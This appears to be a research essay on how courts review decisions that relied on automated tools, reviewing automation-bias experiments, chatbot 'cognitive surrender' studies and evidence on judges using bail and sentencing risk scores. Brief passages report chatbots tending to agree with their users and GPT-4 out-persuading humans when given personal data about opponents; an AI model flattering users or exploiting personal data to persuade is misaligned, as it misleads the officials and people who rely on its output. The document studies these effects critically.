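# Judicial deference to automated analysis and court review of decisions based on AI

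## What does it mean for a court to defer, and what changes when a machine did the analysis?

Judicial deference means that a court accepts another decision-maker's judgement, wholly or partly, instead of forming its own. It comes up mostly in appeals and in challenges to government action, where a judge reviewing a decision by a trial court, a minister or an agency has to settle how much of the work to redo. Many of those decisions now rest on automated analysis. Police officers act on face matches and number-plate alerts, visa officials read risk ratings, and benefits agencies use software to pick out claims for investigation. A court reviewing one of these decisions has to judge both how far to trust the official and how far the official should have trusted the software.

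US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in an inventory updated in April 2026, 445 of them "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). AI was not yet in wide use in British government when the National Audit Office surveyed it in 2024, but 70% of the bodies surveyed were piloting and planning it, according to Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, in *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025).

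### Deference, standard of review and evidentiary weight

Writers on deference disagree about how much a court has to give up before the word applies. Horwitz, in *Three Faces of Deference*, describes a decision-maker who substitutes someone else's judgement for its own. Lawson and Seidman (2019), in *Deference*, adopt a much looser sense, based on how American federal courts use the term. Those courts speak of deference both when they merely take an earlier decision into account and when they let a decision stand unless no reasonable person could have reached it. In Britain, the lecture *Principle and Pragmatism in Public Law* (2019) sets a higher threshold, "overwhelming weight", and recalls that Lord Hoffmann disliked the word "deference" for its "overtones of servility". A graded sense suits automated tools best, because an official can let a computer's output influence a decision slightly,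 influence it heavily or determine it entirely.

A standard of review sets how wrong a decision must be before a court will overturn it. *Standard of Review (state and Federal)*, a 1994 primer, warns that these standards share no common unit, because some measure an amount of evidence while others describe a point of view or an impression. Evidentiary weight is separate from the standard of review. It is how much a piece of evidence should influence the person deciding, once that person is allowed to consider it.

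Suppose a benefits agency's fraud-detection tool gives a woman's claim a risk score of 90 out of 100, but her bank statements look ordinary. A hearing officer has to decide how much evidentiary weight to give the score against the statements. The officer gives it a great deal and stops her payments. She goes to court, where the standard of review lets the judge set the finding aside only if no reasonable officer could have made it. The judge would have believed the bank statements but thinks a reasonable officer could have disagreed, and so defers by letting the finding stand.

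So a judge can think a score deserved little weight and still uphold the decision that relied on it. The Ninth Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court for the western United States, says in its guide to standards of review that if a trial judge's account of the evidence is plausible, the appeals court may not reverse, even if it would have weighed the evidence differently. Masur and Ouellette make the same point about patents. Because the law presumes a patent valid, a court that refuses to strike one down has not found that the patent office was right to grant it. They also found that judges repeatedly overlook this and rely on rulings made under one standard of deference to decide questions under another. Years later, a court could cite the benefits case above as authority that the fraud score is reliable, even though no judge ever found that it was.

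### The ladder of review

Standards of review range from no deference to a great deal. The table lists the main American standards, as the Ninth Circuit describes them, and the English test of rationality, as Sales describes it. The order is only approximate towards the bottom of the table, where the tests overlap.

| Standard | What it usually covers | When the court overturns |
|---|---|---|
| De novo (a fresh decision) | Questions of law | When the court itself would decide otherwise |
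| Clear error | A trial judge's findings of fact | When the court has a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake |
| Abuse of discretion | A trial judge's discretionary rulings | When the ruling lies beyond reasonable justification |
| Substantial evidence | An agency's findings of fact | When no reasonable mind could accept the evidence as adequate |
| Arbitrary and capricious | An agency's choices and its reasoning | When the agency used factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem, or drew a conclusion with no rational link to the facts |
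| Rationality (England) | Decisions of public authorities | When the decision falls outside the range of reasonable responses |

How closely a court reviews a decision depends on who used the tool. The Ninth Circuit lists reasonable suspicion (the specific grounds police need for a brief stop) among the questions it has decided afresh, and it has treated probable cause for searching a car without a warrant the same way. It still accepts the trial judge's findings about what happened unless they are clearly wrong. When an agency refuses a disability claim with the help of a model, the court applies one of the more lenient tests. Courts could therefore review decisions based on the same software, with the same error rate, more strictly in a police case than in a disability case.

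The 2022 guide is out of date on *Chevron* deference, named after a 1984 case. Under that rule, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, until the Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges must now keep two steps strictly apart, being tougher on whether an agency acted lawfully and easier on how it used its discretion, and reports that some courts still blur them. For automation, this means that a court decides for itself whether a statute lets an agency make decisions by software at all, but reviews only leniently whether the agency relied on the software sensibly. Sales also tells English officials to ask first whether they have the legal power to make decisions this way.

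Judges defer partly because others know more. During the deliberations over *Chevron*, Caputo recounts, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." *A Theory of Judicial Deference* (Baker and Kornhauser, 2015) models this argument formally. It distinguishes "global" facts, which everyone knows, from "local" facts, which only the trial court or agency knows. An appeals court that cannot see the local facts may act rationally in leaving alone a decision it has strong reason to think wrong. Judges also defer for democratic reasons, since ministers and legislators answer to voters and judges mostly do not. *Human rights, proportionality and the judicial function* (2014) discusses a 2014 judgment in which Lord Sumption held that, even in human rights cases, the most exacting review does not hand the decision itself to the courts. A third reason for deference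 is that disputes have to end at some point, and at a bearable cost.

Expertise is the most important reason for deference when a machine has done the analysis. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (2025) describes an "extreme degree of deference" in American law to agencies on statistics and modelling. Courts reject an agency's choice of scientific model only when the model bears no rational relationship to the data. A predictive tool therefore appears to fall in the area that judges examine least closely. But according to the paper, this deference assumes that the agency has experts and that they did the work. An agency may rely on outside analysis if it judges for itself whether that analysis is reliable. Horwitz argues more generally that officials should claim deference only for decisions they reached in the full and fair exercise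 of their authority or knowledge. An official who copies down a score without knowing what it measures has a weak claim to deference based on either authority or knowledge.

### What the tools produce

A tool here is any automated system whose output an official uses, from a license plate reader to a language model (software that generates text). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) quotes a US statute that defines AI as a system able to make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". That wording suggests that tools can usefully be sorted by how much work they leave for the official.

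The simplest output is a detection or a match, such as finding that a plate is on a list of stolen cars or that a face resembles a photograph. An officer can often check it by looking. A score is harder to check. The UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool to give applicants risk ratings, which Sales notes had a significant effect on who got a visa. Examining one applicant cannot show whether a "high risk" rating was correct, because the rating is a forecast drawn from other people's cases. A recommendation goes further and proposes an action, such as opening an investigation into a benefit claim.

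When a machine drafts a text for an official to sign, such as a police report or a letter of reasons, the machine's statements appear alongside the official's own knowledge, and a later reader may be unable to tell them apart. Uses of generative AI, which can produce such text, rose nine-fold in the US federal government between 2023 and 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026).

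A tool makes a complete decision when it leaves the official nothing to do in the individual case. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes a hypothetical model at the Social Security Administration that approves a disability claim when it predicts a very high chance of success and sends the least promising claims to a slower track. Lawyers sometimes call this taking the human "out of the loop". A risk score is also a complete decision if officials never depart from it, regardless of the tool's official label.

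Tools also differ in how they arrive at an output. With a fixed rule, a person wrote the instructions, such as to refuse a claim if household income exceeds a set figure. Anyone who can read the rule can trace the refusal back to it and argue that the figure is wrong. Developers build a learned model without writing such a rule. They supply many examples, often past cases with their outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples. Traditional statistics falls between the two. Sales explains that humans choose the variables and the results show how much each one contributes, whereas a learning algorithm finds its own patterns and does not tie its answer to particular variables in that way.

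*Machine Rulemaking* spells out what this does to anyone checking the work. Engineers cannot say how a given input led to a given output. They can still describe the training data, the thing the model predicts and its error rates in testing. The patterns may also make no sense to a human being. In another of the note's hypotheticals, a model at the Food and Drug Administration predicts that drugs which patients take by mouth, and which share a certain chemical structure and certain ingredients, will harm children. The agency cannot explain why, and its historical data do not support the finding, but the model has predicted well in the past. Some models also keep adjusting while in use, so that the version a court examines may differ from the one behind the decision. (Many do not, and change only when the developer updates them.)

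Fixed rules can also be hard for a court to understand. Sales distinguishes opacity caused by complexity from opacity that is deliberate, to protect a company's intellectual property, and opacity that arises because most people cannot read code. The last two kinds can hide a ten-line rule as well as a learned model.

### From machine to official to court

In each of these decisions, a machine produces an output, an official relies on it, and a court reviews what the official did. The official may trust the machine, and the court may trust the official. For example, an officer might arrest a man because software matched his face to a still from a shop's camera. The officer assumes the software is good because the department bought it. The judge asks whether the officer acted reasonably on the information available, and gives some credit to the officer's training and experience. Both have acted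 in a familiar and even defensible way, but neither has asked how often the software gets a match wrong.

Dotan distinguishes two kinds of deference. In "disagreement deference", a decision-maker examines someone else's decision and thinks it wrong, but accepts it for other reasons. In "avoidance deference", the decision-maker accepts it without examining some or all of it. If an official doesn't examine a machine's output and a court then doesn't examine the official's reliance on it, nobody has checked the output, even though it appears to have been reviewed twice.

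In 2016, Arkansas hired a software company to automate its assessments of disabled people's needs. According to The Regulatory Review, the resulting system reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". Anyone who compared the output with the patient could have spotted the error. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron concluded that judicial review of such failures had been of limited value, because people tend so strongly to defer to a computer's findings and because the systems lacked audit trails that might have shown the reasons for a decision. The first reason is a psychological claim, about what researchers call automation bias, and it needs evidence of its own. The second would hamper even a judge who was sceptical of the computer's findings.

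Ordinary court procedure adds to the difficulty. Sales notes that English judicial review usually involves no oral evidence, little expert evidence and no order to disclose documents. The court relies instead on the public body's duty to explain the relevant facts candidly. An authority that bought a tool without learning how it works can be candid and still tell the court very little. In the United States, The Regulatory Review reports, vendors' licensing terms often shield a tool's design and training data, so the agency itself does not have that information. Caputo adds that when American courts do look at the substance of a decision, they often ask whether it is plausible, not whether it is correct. That test may not catch a false face match, which can be plausible.

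Agencies have always relied on experts whom judges could not follow, and Sales accepts that courts have met many of the difficulties of automated analysis before with statistical evidence. Courts cannot directly observe an official's reasoning either. But The Regulatory Review argues that human staff work under safeguards that do not apply to software, because they swear an oath of office and whistleblower laws protect them. A human adviser can also answer a judge's questions. Scale is perhaps the larger difference. A doctor's mistake affects that doctor's patients, while a mistake in an algorithm, as Sales observes, can spread quickly across a very large number of cases, so a court that lets it pass once may be letting it pass in all of them.

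Judges encounter these tools in two roles. A judge who reads a defendant's risk score before setting bail is using the tool, much like the officer with a face match or the caseworker with a fraud flag. A judge who hears a challenge to the caseworker's decision is reviewing someone else's use of it. The bail judge can disregard a score that looks wrong, but the reviewing judge often cannot, because under a deferential standard of review a judge may not decide the matter afresh.

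Evidence about how judges use algorithmic scores in their own decisions carries over poorly to how they review officials who used them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decision-making, concludes that algorithmic risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges override them at high rates. This is evidence against judges simply following the scores, although the review also finds limited evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse. It leaves open whether the same judges, when reviewing an official's decision, would notice that the official had followed a score without thinking.

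## Do people trust machines more than they trust other people?

Calo and Citron blamed the weakness of judicial review partly on people's tendency to defer to a computer's findings. Lawyers often repeat this claim, which combines two ideas: that people follow a machine when they have good reason not to, and that they would be warier of the same advice from a person. Testing the second idea requires a comparison group that gets its advice from a person, and many of the best-known experiments have no such group. Studies that include one have had mixed results.

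### Following a faulty aid

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output, or on its failure to give an alert, when other available information shows that the machine is wrong. Research on it began in aviation, and the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a much-cited experiment in 1999. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six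 others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives these rates as 41% and 3%. Researchers call such misses "omission errors". When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though a gauge they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Following a wrong instruction is called a "commission error". Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

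Still, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The experiment compared students who had a machine aid with students who had no adviser, so it can't show that students would have resisted the same bad instructions from a human co-pilot.

Skitka then asked whether people discount contrary evidence or never look at it. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down, and told them how reliable each source was. The students mostly went with the more reliable source, and showed no significant preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable. This suggests that the students in the simulator had not checked their gauges. Similarly, an official who acts on a fraud flag when the file shows no sign of fraud may never have opened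 the file.

Professionals make these errors too. In a simulated flight that Aviation Today describes, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although five other fire indicators were available. Afterwards the same pilots said the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) reports that by 2012 a review of 74 papers had concluded that automation bias was "fairly robust and generic".

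### The same advice from a machine or a person

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared how people respond to advice from an algorithm and from other people, which Skitka's simulator experiment did not do. The researchers asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds), and let them guess again. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged 415 people's guesses.

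The researchers measured influence with a number called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Suppose a participant first guesses 143 pounds, 20 pounds below the advice. If the second guess is 152, the participant has moved 9 of those 20 pounds, which gives the advice a weight of 0.45. A second guess of 149 gives it a weight of 0.30. The weight ranges from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it completely. In the experiment, the average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from other people. Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. They found it again when people forecast the popularity of songs and guessed who would find whom attractive. Researchers whom they asked to predict the results had expected the opposite.

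A weight of 0.45 isn't excessive. According to Logg and colleagues, someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should usually average it with their own guess, which gives the advice a weight of 0.50, but people tend to move only 30% to 35% of the way toward it. The advice in this experiment was within a pound of the correct answer, so people took good advice more seriously than they otherwise would have because it was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

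An earlier and equally famous paper, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), seems to show the reverse. It reports five studies with about 2,400 participants in total. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. Before the main task, some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat them. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this algorithm aversion to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

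The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 studies who had seen neither forecaster at work chose the model more often than they chose a human. People seem to trust an algorithm fairly well at first, then lose much of that trust when they see it make mistakes.

Public officials may not trust algorithms more than they trust people. Kazim and Tomlinson summarise three studies that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants. Participants played school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. For each teacher, they had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a numerical prediction of future performance. The researchers told one group that the number came from an algorithm and the other that it came from a person. In the first two studies, the stated source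 made no significant difference. In the third, the participants were civil servants, and they were less likely to follow the number when told it came from an algorithm.

Shortly before the third study, the Dutch press had covered a scandal over the tax authorities' use of an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk in childcare benefit claims. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials wary. They also suggest that many participants had little experience of such tools, whereas pilots use reliable automation every day and have learned to trust it. If that is right, officials could become more deferential as they get used to their tools.

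The second study also tested "selective adherence", the tendency to take advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The researchers gave the teacher with the lowest score a traditionally Moroccan name in one group and a traditionally Dutch name in the other. Participants were significantly more likely to act on the low score when the name was Moroccan. Unlike the third study, this one did not test civil servants, so it does not establish that officials behave the same way. But it suggests that an office could override its tool often and still follow it mainly when the advice confirms a prejudice, a pattern that an average rate of deference would hide.

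Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* repeats a suggestion that the conflict between aversion and appreciation arises because people prefer algorithms when deciding for others and humans when deciding for themselves. If this is right, officials should lean towards the machine, since they nearly always decide for others. The Dutch results don't fit this explanation well, because the participants were deciding about other people's jobs and showed no such preference.

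### Language models and "cognitive surrender"

The algorithms in these older experiments produced a number or an alert. A language model can answer almost any question and give reasons for its answer. Since 2025, researchers have begun to measure how people respond to these answers.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides one's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people delegate a limited task, such as using a calculator for a sum, but still direct the thinking themselves. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles designed to suggest a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball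 costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants with access to AI could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. In the first experiment, people consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

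The table shows the share of puzzles that participants got right. In the third experiment, the researchers paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

| Group | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

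These figures are stronger evidence than the 79.8% because the table counts everyone who had access to the chatbot, not just those who chose to open it, perhaps because they were stuck. But "surrender" is a strong word for what the researchers observed. They recorded only which answers people gave, so a participant who read the chatbot's rationale carefully and found it convincing would look the same as one who copied the answer. They also had no comparison group that received wrong answers from a confident person.

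Wrong advice from AI can also lead people to answer when they would otherwise say "I don't know". In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people with access to it. In a later experiment that also measured confidence, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. The effect was just as large when the advice appeared on screen unrequested, as a fraud flag does for a caseworker.

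This result may matter more to courts than the puzzles do, because the law often requires officials to withhold judgment when the evidence is weak. Without software, an officer might say that a blurry photograph could be anyone, but might name a suspect if the software supplied one. But the participants were answering trivia questions with at most ten cents at stake on each. They also had no case file to check, so they may have reasonably assumed that the AI knew more about the films than they did.

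In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle (2026) applies this research to the police. He opens with the arrest of Angela Lipps in Tennessee in 2025, after facial recognition software linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Vagle argues that officers come to treat such tools as a replacement for their own professional judgement. The arrest is consistent with his argument, but it doesn't show whether the same officers would have checked a human informant's tip any more carefully. Shaw and Nave didn't test police officers either.

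### Why people follow machines

Vagle first attributes this trust to perceived objectivity. People take a machine's output as a dispassionate analysis of all the data, which he calls a "view from nowhere". The best support comes from the weight-guessing experiment, in which a label alone changed how people treated identical advice. Logg and colleagues also cite work from 1998 in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought an "expert system" had produced it. But this evidence doesn't show why the label matters, since people may think algorithms are accurate without thinking they are neutral. The effect also has limits. People have preferred their friends' recommendations to an algorithm's for books and jokes, and a doctor's recommendation of an operation to a computer's.

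The evidence that people are saving effort is somewhat better. Skitka's written scenarios suggest that people go wrong because they don't do the work of looking at the other evidence. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong. But Skitka's students rated the simulator task just as difficult with the aid as without it and reported trying just as hard, so if they were saving effort, they didn't notice.

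According to research that Kazim and Tomlinson review, workload can make even people who distrust a tool rely on it too much. The risk rises when people must divide their attention among several tasks. It also rises in a single task if checking the machine is complicated, as it would be for most risk scores. Too little work may also be a problem, because people may stop paying attention. An official may therefore truthfully tell a tribunal that they did not trust the system, even if they consistently followed it.

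Another proposed mechanism is diffusion of blame, in which people feel less responsible for a task they share with a machine, much as they make less effort in a group. Skitka found that students who said the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. But they answered that question after the flights, so those who had relied on the aid may just have been describing what they did. In another experiment with 144 students, she put some in two-person crews and found that the second person reduced neither kind of error. This is discouraging for any office that relies on a second signature.

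People also judge a human source by cues that a machine doesn't supply, such as a witness's hesitation or grudge against the accused. Vagle notes that AI output keeps the same authoritative tone even when a chatbot miscounts the letters in "strawberry". Shaw and Nave's results fit this explanation, because participants' confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. The support is only indirect, since Shaw and Nave's chatbot always sounded confident. A proper test would vary how much doubt the machine expresses and keep its answers the same.

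Of the ways machines gain people's trust, fluent explanation is the most specific to language models. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment with 900 participants in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political topics when it had personal information about its opponents. The experiment compares machines with humans directly, but it concerns the quality of the argument rather than the authority of the source. A well-written police report might mislead a judge in the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it. Vagle adds that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which increases trust. An officer who already suspects someone could then get a fluent case for that suspicion from a chatbot, and selective adherence would make the officer more likely to accept it.

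### What moves people between aversion and over-reliance

Seeing a machine make errors has the clearest effect on trust. Kazim and Tomlinson describe a 2003 study in which people trusted an automated aid at first and then, after watching it fail, distrusted even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might fail restored their reliance on it, even when that reliance wasn't warranted. Many officials rarely see the errors that would make them sceptical. A caseworker who stops a benefit because of a risk score, for example, may never learn that the claim was honest.

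*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Agencies often cite an official's power to adjust a score as a safeguard. That power may be a safeguard, but it may also make the official more comfortable with the score.

Expertise can lower or raise people's trust in machines. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. *Man and machine* reports that judges often override risk scores too. But trained pilots shut down a healthy engine because of one computer message. The pilots may have been more trusting because they had used dependable automation for years, while the national security professionals were used to relying on themselves.

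The type of task matters partly because people think machines are suited to some questions, such as weather forecasts, but not to others. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, people's preference for an algorithm's estimate also weakened when they had to choose between it and their own. Many comparisons between machine and human advice may therefore overstate how readily an experienced officer would abandon a firm view.

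Time pressure did not noticeably increase deference to a chatbot in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, which had 485 participants. Some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They got fewer answers right than people without a limit, but they consulted the chatbot no more often. When they did consult it and it was wrong, they followed it about as often (72% against 75%). A lack of time could still matter in police work, where checking a match may take hours.

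In the third experiment, payment and immediate feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers from 20% to 42%. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people asked the AI for advice less often when a wrong answer could cost them money. When the researchers reminded them of the stakes before every question, people with access to AI declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%. People without AI declined 41% of the time under the same stakes.

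The evidence on accountability is more mixed. In a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable for their own reasons double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. In Skitka's crew experiment, telling students that they must verify the aid made little difference, as did putting the word "Verify" on the screen. Teaching them about automation bias cut the number of instructions they wrongly followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

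### When following the machine is justified

People in these experiments deferred to machines only under some conditions, so the results contradict a general rule that people trust machines more than other people. When people do defer, they may be right to. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies of forecasts about health and behaviour, in which algorithms were on average 10% more accurate than human forecasters. Rejecting such a forecast on a hunch is also an error, even though it looks like independent judgment.

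In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to a chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14.3 when it was wrong. If people had used the chatbot the same way regardless of its error rate, access would have raised their average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Participants who received payment and feedback were better at the puzzles on their own, so they had less to gain and more to lose. For them, the chatbot would have had to be right more than about 53% of the time. Relying on the same tool can therefore be sensible for a weak decision-maker but harmful for a strong one.

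A court can't infer bias just because an official agreed with a machine. It would need to know how often the tool is wrong, how well officials do without it, and what other evidence was available in the case. That other evidence can settle the question by itself. The students in Skitka's study were right to use an aid that improved their overall score, but they should not have obeyed it when a gauge they knew to be accurate showed that nothing had happened.

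## Do judges and police officers follow machine advice in practice?

Many participants in the experiments on automation bias were students or other members of the public. Judges and police officers decide real cases, often with years of experience, so studies of their decisions are a better guide to what happens in court. These studies cover judges both as users of risk scores and as reviewers of police who relied on a machine, and judges seem to behave quite differently in the two roles.

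### How far a risk score moves a bail judge

The best evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses an arrested person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, either to release the person on a signature or to require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random, and decided the rest without them.

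*Man and machine* reports that judges in the trial followed the recommendations 70% of the time. In the trial's own figures, however, 70% is how often the judge agreed with a recommendation that the judge had not seen (659 of 943 cases), so it does not measure reliance. When the judge did see the recommendation, agreement rose to 75.5% (716 of 948). A judge and a formula that both use a criminal record will often reach the same answer independently. Some agreement would also occur by chance, since both favour release on a signature in most cases. If the judge's decisions had been assigned to cases at random, they would still have matched the formula about 57% of the time.

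So only the rise of 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18, is evidence that the recommendation influenced the judge. Given the size of the trial, the true figure could plausibly be from about 2 to 10 points. The table uses counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues to show how often the judge required cash bail.

| Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
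| Release on a signature | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |

The judge moved towards the recommendation in both directions, but still rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail. The trial may slightly understate the PSA's influence, because a judge who sees the scores in half of all cases can learn what they usually look like and apply that knowledge to the other half.

Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Accuracy was hard to measure because nobody can observe how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment helps because both groups should contain the same proportion of people who would miss court or reoffend if released on a signature. The judge required cash bail about equally often in each group (25% and 26%), so if the recommendations had helped the judge identify risky people, fewer of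 those released on a signature should have missed court or reoffended when the judge saw the recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference. They also estimated that following the formula in every case would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because more people would have faced cash bail unnecessarily. These are interim results, and the researchers present them mainly to illustrate their method.

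### When judges override, and when they don't

Sentencing judges in Virginia also used their tool selectively. The state introduced it in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders who could receive an alternative to prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. An earlier version of the paper found that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but judges were consistently lenient to young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, which counts against the idea that officials grow more deferential as they get used to a tool.

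A more recent study of Virginia found a different effect on jail time. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that, in a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions, judges who relied on the tool imposed markedly less jail time, although racial bias persisted. Both findings could be right if the tool shortened sentences for low-risk offenders and lengthened them for others, leaving total incarceration almost unchanged.

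Judges may override an algorithm for reasons other than risk. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old may know that teenagers often reoffend but think that youth reduces blame. Bail decisions are a better test of a judge's skill at prediction because they depend much more on risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a US city and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges would have done as well by overriding recommendations at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

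*Man and machine* compares the better and weaker judges in a sample of only 62. The better judges were less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult or people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. A judge who often overrides the algorithm is therefore independent but not necessarily right. In Dane County, by contrast, the formula did worse than the judge, so a court can't assume that either is generally better.

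A recommendation can also influence judges without telling them anything new about the defendant. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail in Kentucky, where only some cases came with an algorithmic recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that the judges' decisions changed even where the algorithm's predictions of risk had not. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. If a released defendant reoffends, a judge who followed the machine's advice can share the blame, while a judge who released the defendant against that advice takes all of it.

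Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Because the change was so brief, the judges seem to have been avoiding blame rather than coming to trust the algorithm.

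Other judges ignore their tools. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 criminal judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly disregarded the state's sentencing tool, which they called "useless" and "boring". *Man and machine* concludes that research on risk scores does not suggest over-reliance by judges. That fairly describes the average judge, but the results from Kentucky and from elections suggest that judges do rely on a recommendation when it protects them.

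### Judges and language models

Nearly all of this evidence concerns simple tools. The PSA's weights appear to have been calculated with a standard statistical method and rounded to whole numbers. *Man and machine* found only one risk tool in real-world use, at Pennsylvania's parole board, that used more advanced machine learning. Judges who ignore a risk score might still accept a well-written argument or draft judgment from a language model.

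In a December 2025 survey of US federal judges, over 60% said they had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). The most common use was legal research. Only 112 of the 502 judges contacted responded, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), so judges interested in AI may be over-represented.

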